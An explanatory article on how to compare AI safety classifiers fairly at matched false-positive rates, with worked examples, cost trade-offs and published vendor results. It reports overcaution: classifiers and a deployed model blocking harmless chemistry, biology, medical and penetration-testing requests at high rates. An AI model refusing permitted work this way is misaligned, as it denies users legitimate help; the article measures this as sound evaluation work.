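# Comparing AI safety classifiers at matched false-positive rates

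## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or harmless under a policy. Companies run one alongside a chatbot or AI agent to catch content such as a request for a nerve-agent recipe or an answer that encourages self-harm. The classifier reads a user's prompt or the main model's response and returns a label, often with a score for how strongly the content resembles a violation. Many sources call it a guardrail or guard model.

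Every classifier misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Moving its cutoff usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A classifier that catches more harm may therefore be better, or its vendor may simply have chosen a cutoff that flags more content. Evaluators can distinguish between these explanations by setting every classifier to wrongly flag the same share of harmless content, then comparing how much harm each one catches.

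### Where it sits and what form it takes

*SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts them by the stage at which they act: before the main model reads the prompt, while it computes, or after it has written a response. An input filter can stop a bad request early, so the main model doesn't have to run. An output filter can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but the system may have to hold the text back until the check has finished, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Other classifiers check stored logs. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI company Reflection built for teams who review past conversations. A false flag on a stored log takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't deny a user an answer, as a false flag on the input does.

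One common kind of safety classifier is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned (trained further on labeled examples) to apply a fixed policy. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute's WildGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Iris Content Guard, which returns a score for each of the 14 categories of harm in Reflection's policy. A customer whose policy differs has to retrain the model or accept the mismatch.

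Other models take the policy as input at run time. Shieldstral, a small open model, receives the policy as a yes-or-no question in plain language and returns a score for the answer, as Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing from a supplied policy before it gives a verdict. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content. NVIDIA's model supports both custom policies and ordinary screening of prompts and responses, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026).

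A company can also call a hosted service instead of running the model itself. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories and a yes-or-no field named "flagged". Amazon and Microsoft sell filters with a few named levels instead of a numerical cutoff.

The last form, a probe, reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Since the main model has already produced the activations, the only extra computation is running the probe, and Google now runs such probes on Gemini. Reflection's newer Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and scores every token (a word or part of a word).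 In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set it to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Using a probe requires access to the main model's internals, which most customers of a hosted model don't have.

Developers also chain these forms together. Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), passes all traffic through a simple probe and sends some of it to a second stage that uses more compute. A chain is treated as one classifier when counting errors, because only the final result, flagged or not, matters.

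### From scores to error rates

Most classifiers give each item a score, and items that score at or above a threshold count as flagged. Some classifiers write only a verdict such as "unsafe", but testers can derive a score from the probability the model gave that word, as in *TWGuard* (2026).

With a threshold in place and a correct label for every item, four outcomes are possible. A harmful item that the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it lets through is a false negative (FN), or miss. A harmless item that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it lets through is a true negative (TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

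- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN). Other names are recall and true-positive rate. The miss rate is one minus this.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The detection rate covers only harmful items and the false-positive rate only harmless ones, so neither depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test. Precision and F1 depend on that proportion, so a classifier with high precision on a balanced test can have low precision on real traffic, where harm is rare.

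The detection rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold make up the classifier's operating point. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so each rate rises or stays the same. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it is the AUC.

A tester should get these rates by counting flags at the threshold in use, but published code does not always do so. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines 21 classifiers for AI agents whose public code estimated the rates by drawing straight lines between neighboring thresholds. For one classifier, the code gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but direct counting found 23 false flags among 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate for 19 of the 21 classifiers.

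### Two classifiers on the same test

Suppose a tester runs two classifiers, A and B, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items at their default settings. B flags 10 of the harmless items and A flags more, so the tester raises A's threshold until it also flags 10.

| | A, default | B, default | A, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged (TP) | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| Harmful items missed (FN) | 100 | 200 | 300 |
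| Harmless items flagged (FP) | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless items passed (TN) | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

At default settings, classifier A catches 100 more harmful items than classifier B but flags ten times as many harmless ones. F1 gives misses and false flags the same weight, so A, with 200 errors, scores slightly higher than B, with 210. When both are set to flag 1% of harmless items, B catches 800 harmful items and A catches 700.

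A's lead at the default settings therefore came from its looser threshold, at least for a buyer who can accept flagging only 1% of harmless content. For a buyer who can accept 10%, the table doesn't show which classifier would catch more. With a looser threshold, B would catch at least 800 items and possibly more than 900, but finding out requires running it at that threshold.

### Why default settings do not compare

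When a vendor sets a default threshold, it decides which error matters more. Microsoft's filters block content of medium severity or above by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Amazon lets customers set the filter strength to none, low, medium or high. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "low" blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, and "high" blocks anything classified as harmful, even with low confidence. A test of Amazon's filter therefore measures its performance at one of these strengths.

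The resulting operating points differ widely. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives averages over several benchmarks for four guards, each run as its developer intended. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 3.8% of harmless items and missed 50.2% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% and missed 34.5%, WildGuard flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%, and NVIDIA's Aegis flagged 18.7% and missed 16.7%. WildGuard is better than Aegis on both measures, and changing Aegis's threshold to flag fewer harmless items could only add to its misses. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 can't be ranked from these results, because WildGuard catches more harmful items but flags nearly three times as many harmless ones. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's hosted service blocked only 46% of harmful medical questions but almost no harmless ones.

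Reversals like the one between A and B occur in real tests. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris Content Guard with seven open models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 harmless requests, once at default settings and once with each threshold set to flag at most 5% of the harmless requests. Some of the open models were general-purpose models that received Reflection's policy as a prompt. The table shows six of the tested configurations. The detection rates at default settings are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-flag counts.

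| Classifier | F1, default | Harmless flagged, default | Harmful caught, default | Harmful caught at 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | about 91% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | about 87% | 46.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | about 88% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 78.4% | 29.3% | about 86% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 4.8% | about 65% | 66.1% |
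| Qwen3Guard, loose | 64.0% | 5.9% | about 50% | 47.1% |

DeepSeek's model nearly ties with Iris Content Guard on F1 but falls 32 points behind when the false-positive rate is limited to 5%. The DeepSeek model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a slightly stricter threshold removes many correct flags along with the false ones. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard moves from fifth place in the table to second. Qwen3Guard is an even clearer case because its strict and loose rows come from the same model, which labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. The strict reading counts "controversial" as a violation. It scores 14 points higher than the loose reading on F1, mostly because it flags far more content of every kind, but 4 points lower at the 5% limit.

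Reflection built the winning classifier, wrote the test suite and ran the test, so the size of its lead warrants caution. The change in how its competitors rank against each other is harder to attribute to self-interest.

Matching the false-positive rate can also shrink the measured difference between two systems. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a system that checked prompts and then reviewed selected responses had only a small advantage over a simple prompt filter once both refused the same share of harmless requests, and the advantage did not appear consistently on held-out data. By contrast, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a small classifier that performs about as well as a larger reasoning guard on ordinary measures but much better at a strict false-positive rate.

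Artificial Analysis publishes both error rates beside its headline F1 averages. This is better than publishing F1 alone, because readers can see when two products have different operating points. They still cannot tell how each product would perform at the other's false-positive rate.

### Why AUC does not settle the matter

AUC summarizes a classifier's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. For a safety classifier, it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (adapted from MedCalc's *ROC Curve Analysis*). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

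The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates. Half the width of the ROC plot covers false-positive rates above 50%, at which no one would run a classifier on live traffic. The range below 1% is one hundredth of the width and can add at most 0.01 to the AUC, so a classifier could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, plots two ROC curves with the same AUC. With the false-positive rate held below 10%, one reaches a detection rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

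AUC is equivalent to an average over a range of thresholds. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls it incoherent as a measure when each item's classification depends only on its own score and one threshold, as is normally the case with a safety classifier.

Testers can restrict the area to low false-positive rates, which helps, but the result is still an average over those rates. In Reflection's test, DeepSeek's model has a slightly larger area than GLM's on requests over the range from 0 to 10% (0.479 against 0.476, on a scale from 0 to 1). At the 5% limit, however, DeepSeek's model catches 46.6% of harmful requests, while GLM's catches 51.2%.

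Some vendors publish only the area under a curve. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the curve of precision against detection rate for each category of harm. The values run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer cannot work out from these values how many harmless messages the "flagged" field will catch.

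### The steps of a sound comparison

The buyer first chooses a tolerable false-positive rate. The tester then collects harmful and harmless items that none of the classifiers saw in training, labels them all under one policy, and sets some aside as a calibration set. On that set, the tester adjusts each classifier's threshold until it flags the chosen share of harmless items, then keeps the threshold fixed. The tester uses the remaining items to measure each classifier's detection rate, with a margin of error, and to check how close its false-positive rate is to the chosen one. Whoever publishes the result reports the thresholds, who ran the test, and who paid for it.

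## Choosing the false-positive rate at which to compare

The false-positive rate a buyer can tolerate depends on how much traffic the classifier will process, how much of that traffic is harmful, what the system does with flagged items, and how serious each kind of error is. Benchmarks don't provide this information. On a large service where harm is rare, even a 5% limit can produce more false alarms than reviewers could read.

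### From daily traffic to a rate

Take a service that receives a million requests a day, 0.1% of them harmful. That share is the prevalence, and here it means 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. Suppose the service runs a classifier that detects 78.6% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 5%, the result that Ovalle and colleagues report for Iris Content Guard. Each day the classifier catches 786 harmful requests, misses 214 and flags 49,950 harmless ones. Only about 1.5% of its 50,736 flags are correct. In general:

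Precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Precision is much higher on Reflection's test. At the same setting, Iris catches 1,162 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags at most 85 harmless ones, a precision of about 93%. The only difference is that harmful requests make up 46% of the test and 0.1% of the service's traffic. If they made up 1% of the traffic, precision would be about 14%.

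Catching more harmful requests would barely raise precision, because even a classifier that caught all 1,000 could not exceed the precision in the last column below.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 1% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 67% |

If people review every flagged request, their time limits the false-positive rate a service can use. Twenty reviewers who each check 200 requests a day can handle 4,000. Up to 1,000 of those may be real violations, which leaves room for 3,000 false alarms. For a service that receives about a million benign requests a day, that is a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At 5%, the same service would need about 250 reviewers.

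Too many false alarms also change how people treat the remaining flags. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's test of its own detector for attacks on language models, sets a false-positive limit of 1%. According to the paper, operators report that above roughly this rate, users tire of alerts and start to ignore or bypass the detector. The paper calls the limit a deployment choice. It should vary with volume, because 1% of a hundred emails a day is one false alarm, while 1% of the traffic in the example is nearly 10,000.

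The buyer has to estimate prevalence, which is hard when harm is rare. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the example service would contain about ten harmful ones. If the buyer found exactly ten, the true prevalence would probably lie between 0.05% and 0.18%, and the estimate of precision would be about as uncertain. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because almost any sample contains plenty of harmless requests. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labeled sample of their own conversations, since the false-positive rate in production may differ from the rate on the test.

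The tolerable rate also depends on what a flag triggers. In the two-stage system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, down from about 10% in an earlier version. A false flag at the first stage adds some computation, and the user never notices it, so a buyer choosing a first-stage filter could sensibly compare candidates at a false-positive rate of 5% or 10%. In the example, the component that makes the final decision to refuse would block tens of thousands of harmless requests a day at those rates.

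### The break-even rule

A buyer who can put a cost on each kind of error can calculate whether extra detection is worth the extra false alarms. The average cost of errors per request is

prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm.

Now compare two classifiers, one of which has a higher detection rate and also a higher false-positive rate. It is the better choice only if

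Raising the false-positive rate reduces the expected cost of errors when (gain in detection) × prevalence × (cost of a miss) > (rise in false-positive rate) × (1 − prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm).

The earlier example of classifiers A and B shows how much prevalence matters. At default settings, A's detection rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's, and its false-positive rate is 9 points higher. If half the traffic were harmful, A would be better whenever a miss was more than 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a miss would have to be about 900 times as bad.

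The same rule applies when choosing between two thresholds for one classifier. When Reflection loosened the false-positive limit from 5% to 10%, Iris's detection rate on requests rose from 78.6% to 88.6%. With the looser threshold, the example service would catch 100 more harmful requests a day but raise 49,950 more false alarms. The looser threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

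If checking a false alarm costs $1 of a reviewer's time and one missed request in 10,000 leads to harm costing $10 million, the expected cost of a miss is $1,000, and the looser threshold is cheaper by about $50,000 a day. If only one missed request in 100,000 leads to such harm, the expected cost falls to $100 and the stricter threshold is cheaper. A buyer guarding against rare disasters will seldom know this probability to within a factor of ten, so the calculation often gives a range of acceptable false-positive rates.

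Weighing misses against false alarms can also show that a classifier isn't worth running at a given threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, Iris raises about 64 false alarms for every harmful request it catches in the example. If a miss does less than about 64 times as much harm as a false alarm, the service would do better to flag nothing than to use Iris at that rate.

The rule assumes that every error of a given kind has the same cost and that the costs add up. Both assumptions can fail. If the team can check only 4,000 flags, the 4,001st costs more than the first because checking it means leaving another unchecked. An attacker can also rephrase a blocked request and try again, so a detection rate of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten attackers fail. When a buyer knows the review capacity but not the costs, capacity is the firmer basis for a limit.

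### How the rate changes the ranking

Ovalle and colleagues repeated their matched comparison with a false-positive limit of 10%. They ran it on both users' requests and assistants' responses, setting thresholds separately for each. The response test has 1,040 harmful items and 3,298 harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful items that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Requests, 5% limit | Requests, 10% limit | Responses, 5% limit | Responses, 10% limit |
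|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.1% | 84.4% | 39.5% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 66.1% | 74.9% | 35.4% | 67.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 62.3% | 70.4% | 31.0% | 63.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.2% | 80.5% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 47.1% | 61.9% | 64.9% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.6% | 87.3% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
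| Qwen3Guard, strict | 43.2% | 57.9% | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| Shieldstral | 40.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 76.3% |

On requests, DeepSeek's model ranks seventh of nine at a 5% false-positive rate and second at 10%. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model beats it by almost 20 points at 5% but loses to it by more than 12 at 10%. A buyer choosing between the two would reach opposite conclusions depending on which rate the vendor reported.

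The result for DeepSeek's model changes so much between the two limits because its default setting meets the 10% limit, while the 5% limit requires a stricter threshold that discards many correct flags. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model meets the 5% limit on requests by default, so the limit doesn't lower its detection rate there. On responses, its default false-positive rate is 10.1%, and meeting the 5% limit cuts its detection rate to 35.4%.

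Iris comes first in every column on this test, but the size of its lead depends on the false-positive rate. On requests, it leads DeepSeek's model by 32 points at 5% but by only 1.3 points (19 of 1,479 requests) at 10%. The near tie in their F1 scores is therefore about right for a buyer who can accept a 10% rate, but badly misleading for one who can accept only 5%. Reflection sells Iris, so it had a reason to feature the 5% results, although it also published the results at 10%.

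The main table also leaves out a stronger competitor, Qwen3.8-27B at a lower effort setting. Reflection ran the reasoning models at their highest setting, where they write the most text before giving a verdict. At the 5% limit, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at the lower setting, compared with 66.1% at the highest. That cuts Iris's lead over the runner-up from 12.5 points to 8. DeepSeek's model also did better with less effort, catching 55.1%. Reflection published these results in an appendix.

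Results for individual types of harm can differ from the overall ranking. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 81.5% of requests about biological weapons, against 62.3% for the next best model. But it trailed on chemical weapons, where it caught 61.1% and the best competitors caught 65.6%, and on cyberattacks, where it caught 76.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 80.6%. These categories contain between 93 and 157 harmful requests each, so differences of four or five points amount to only a few requests. The thresholds also limit false flags to 5% of all harmless requests, not 5% within each category, so one classifier may flag far more harmless chemistry questions than another. A buyer who cares mainly about chemical weapons would need a comparison with false-positive rates matched on harmless chemistry questions.

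### One rate, several rates or a summary measure

The simplest way to keep people from choosing a rate that flatters a classifier is to fix the rate before anyone sees the results. A buyer with 20 reviewers can write 0.3% into the test plan and rank the classifiers by their detection at that rate. The ranking is directly useful to that buyer, but a buyer with a different limit may learn little from it, as the move from 5% to 10% shows.

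A vendor can instead match its product to each rival's published false-positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa reset their detector's threshold this way for each dataset, and used 1% where the rival had published a detection figure but no false-positive rate. This removes the advantage of a looser threshold wherever the rival's rate is known. However, the rival's settings then determine the rate, which may be far from the one a buyer needs. Where the rival's rate is unknown, the comparison isn't matched.

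Reporting detection at several false-positive rates serves more readers than reporting it at one. A table with detection at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% would show where the ranking of two classifiers reverses, and a buyer could use the column closest to their deployment's false-positive rate. It also lets a vendor choose which result to headline. Naming one rate in advance as the main result and publishing the others beside it mostly solves this problem.

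A partial area under the ROC curve, divided by the width of the range of false-positive rates it covers, gives the average detection rate over that range. Ovalle and colleagues use a range of 0 to 10% and report 0.728 for Iris on requests, 0.549 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.479 for DeepSeek's model. This ordering is reasonable for a buyer who knows only that the eventual false-positive rate will be below 10%, but a buyer who has settled on 10% should know that DeepSeek's model detects more at that rate than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

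The average also gives false-positive rates from 9% to 10% the same weight as rates from 0 to 1%. A service that can tolerate a rate of at most 0.3% needs only a small part of the 0 to 1% range. Lowering the upper limit of the average solves this, but the tester then has to justify the new limit, much as they would justify a single rate.

The partial area is more useful to a developer who doesn't yet know where customers will set their thresholds. Reflection used the partial area to decide how many layers of its original language model to keep. It trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 32 layers. The partial area on requests was 0.770 at layer 18 but only 0.696 at layer 32, so Reflection built Iris from the first 18 layers.

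Cost curves take a different approach. They plot the cost of a classifier's errors against the relative importance of misses, which combines prevalence with the two costs:

w = (prevalence × cost of a miss) / (prevalence × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm)

At any one threshold, the classifier's scaled cost is w × miss rate + (1 − w) × false-positive rate. Plotted against w, this is a straight line from the false-positive rate at w = 0 to the miss rate at w = 1. Each threshold gives a different line, and the lowest line at each w shows the classifier's minimum cost there. The better choice is the classifier with the lower minimum cost at the buyer's w.

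A cost curve, unlike a matched comparison, evaluates each classifier at its own best threshold. Suppose the example service is choosing between DeepSeek's model and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and counts a miss as 300 false alarms. Of the two published thresholds, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b does better at the one with a 5% false-positive rate, where its daily errors are equivalent to 151,650 false alarms. DeepSeek's model does better at 10%, where its daily errors are equivalent to 138,000. DeepSeek's model is therefore the better choice, although it scores almost 20 points lower when both are held to 5%. If the service counts a miss as fewer than about 236 false alarms, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is the better choice.

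Cost curves answer the buyer's question most completely, provided that the buyer can estimate the costs. They don't account for a hard limit on review capacity unless someone adds it separately. They also need results at many thresholds, and Reflection's table gives results at only two. For most published comparisons, it is more practical to fix a main false-positive rate in advance and also report results at several others. If the publisher also releases every item's score and label, readers can calculate the results at any other threshold.

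### Rates at which AI developers run classifiers

Anthropic has published rates far below 5% for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), refused 0.38% of production traffic, a rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* treats as a barrier to wider use. The replacement system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 500 per million, in a trial between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026 that scored live traffic without acting on the scores.

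Anthropic's researchers also compared classifiers at a matched rate while developing this system. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Reflection's stricter limit is 50 times as high.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger biology and cybersecurity skills, and accepted far more false alarms. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, so a false alarm is less disruptive than an outright refusal would be. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said that this fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions.

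Some readers have mistaken Anthropic's 5% figure for a false-positive rate. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate", but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often in their own tests. The figure includes correct blocks as well as false ones, and it counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being falsely flagged, about 5% of 20-request sessions would contain at least one false flag.

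Anthropic deliberately chose a very high false-positive rate for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This reasoning follows the break-even rule, with a miss treated as very harmful. In August the company retrained the classifier under more detailed rules, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic didn't give the rate before or after the change, so a buyer can't tell how many harmless biology questions still trigger the classifier.

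In cybersecurity, Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks to reduce misses, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its policy also blocks exploit development and penetration testing (authorized attacks that test a system's defenses), even though security professionals do both every day. Under this policy, blocking a professional's request for such work doesn't count as a false positive. A customer who employs penetration testers would count it as one, so Anthropic and the customer would report different false-positive rates for the same classifier on the same traffic.

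Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, says that the updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. This comparison is hard to turn into a rate, as is OpenAI's warning about its cyber safeguards. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes a September 2026 post in which OpenAI says its system for Astra "may occasionally flag legitimate activity as potential cyber misuse".

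The table sets the available numbers beside the limits used in the two vendors' tests.

| Classifier | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, first system | 0.38% | Refusals, as a share of production traffic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, final decision | 0.05% | Flags, as a share of production queries |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, first stage | about 5.5% | Traffic sent to the second stage |
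| Claude Fable 5 at launch | under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| Gate AI test | 1% limit | False flags, as a share of harmless test items |
| Iris Content Guard test | 5% and 10% limits | False flags, as a share of harmless test items |

For a final decision to refuse, the lowest deployed rate is a twentieth of Gate AI's limit and a hundredth of Reflection's stricter limit. But the rates count different things and are measured on different harmless items. Most production traffic has nothing to do with weapons and is easy to pass, while Reflection's harmless requests include gray-area ones, which are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If 1% of a service's traffic concerns biology, and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of those requests and nothing else, its false-positive rate over all traffic is only about 0.05%.

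This gap was wide in Anthropic's own tests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), an outside study, also reports that the model refused standard medical exam questions and routine cases of metabolic disease at rates well above 5%. The researchers had no access to the system's internals, so they could not establish whether the biology classifier was responsible.

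A buyer who wants a classifier for biological or cyber misuse needs two false-positive limits, one for ordinary traffic and one for harmless work in the sensitive field. The first may have to be 0.1% or lower. The second can be higher if the buyer can handle false alarms with little disruption, such as by passing flagged requests to a weaker model. Reflection's test is too small to check a 0.1% limit, which would allow at most one false alarm among its 1,716 harmless requests.

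## Building a test suite that is fair to every classifier

A false-positive rate of 1% means little unless the tester says which harmless items it was measured on. Detection rates similarly depend on whose definition of harm the labels follow, how accurate the labels are, and whether a classifier saw the items during training. Any of these factors can favor one classifier before anyone sets a threshold.

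### Ordinary and hard harmless items

Almost any classifier will pass a request for a pancake recipe. Classifiers differ more on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and questions about historical events. The researchers then edited the safe prompts slightly to make 200 unsafe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

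Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to find out whether chat models refuse too much. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Testers now run classifiers on the set too, and the safe prompts work well for this because every flag on them is a false positive. The unsafe prompts are weaker evidence. They were written to expose models that comply with everything, and Röttger and colleagues warn that they aren't a comprehensive test of safety. Each is a single, clearly unsafe English sentence, so a classifier that catches them all may still miss a disguised request.

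Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged far more graduate-level chemistry questions than exam-style ones, and other tests show similar gaps. *Safety-Flag* tested Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose Google model prompted to act as a classifier. The model wrongly flagged 34% of the safe prompts from XSTest but 7% of the harmless items from ToxiChat, a set of online dialogues.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the gap in more detail for detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. They trained three detectors: two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simpler model based on word frequencies. They then gathered 872 hard harmless prompts from public collections by filtering for topics such as security and system prompts, and added 600 more written to resemble attacks. The table shows the share of harmless items that each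 detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Harmless items | DeBERTa | DistilBERT | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Hard prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| Hard prompts written for the test | 48.1% | 48.4% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa's false-positive rate is about 25 times as high on the public hard prompts as on ordinary ones. The choice of hard prompts also changes how the detectors rank. DeBERTa flags fewer of the public hard prompts than the word-frequency model does, but more of the written ones.

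If a tester mixes ordinary and hard items in one pool, the false-positive rate depends largely on the proportions. With its threshold unchanged, DeBERTa has a false-positive rate of about 1.5% when 1% of the pool is public hard prompts and about 16% when half of it is.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for all three detectors, and no threshold kept F1 on the main test at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public hard prompts. With F1 at that level, the lowest false-positive rates on those prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and the lowest for the word-frequency model was 24.1%. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of all the hard harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or higher, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also let many attacks through.

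Yet the same detectors look excellent when the harmless pool is ordinary traffic. At a 1% false-positive rate on that traffic, DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks and DistilBERT 96.3%. A vendor could truthfully publish those figures, but a customer whose users write about computer security would still have a large share of that work blocked.

A fair suite therefore keeps ordinary traffic and hard items in separate pools. The tester can match classifiers on ordinary traffic and report how many hard items each flags at that threshold, or match them separately on each pool. Reflection's test combines the pools. Its writers graded requests as clearly harmless, gray-area but harmless, gray-area but harmful, or clearly harmful, and Ovalle and colleagues apply the 5% limit to the first two grades together. A classifier could meet that limit while flagging many gray-area harmless requests if it flagged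 almost no clearly harmless ones.

A test suite is also unfair if its hard items come from one classifier's past false alarms, because that classifier will do worse on them than classifiers whose mistakes nobody collected. Shire and Kim avoided this by selecting public prompts by topic, regardless of what any detector had flagged.

### Whose definition of harm

A classifier that applies its own policy perfectly will lose points on a test that follows a different policy. *Safety-Flag* reports that ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which covers 14. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers changed the labels of some benchmark items to fit a single policy. They stress that a changed label doesn't mean the benchmark was wrong, since its creators may have defined harm differently.

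Ovalle and colleagues tried to remove such conflicts from ten public benchmark sets, four of requests and six of responses. They had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash judge every item under Reflection's policy, and dropped an item if both judges disagreed with its original label. This removed 891 of 5,582 requests (16.0%) and 1,242 of 7,650 responses (16.2%). The table gives each classifier's F1 on requests at its default setting, averaged over the four request sets.

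| Classifier | Original sets | After filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.055 |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.816 | 0.941 | 0.125 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.779 | 0.942 | 0.163 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.767 | 0.935 | 0.168 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.164 |
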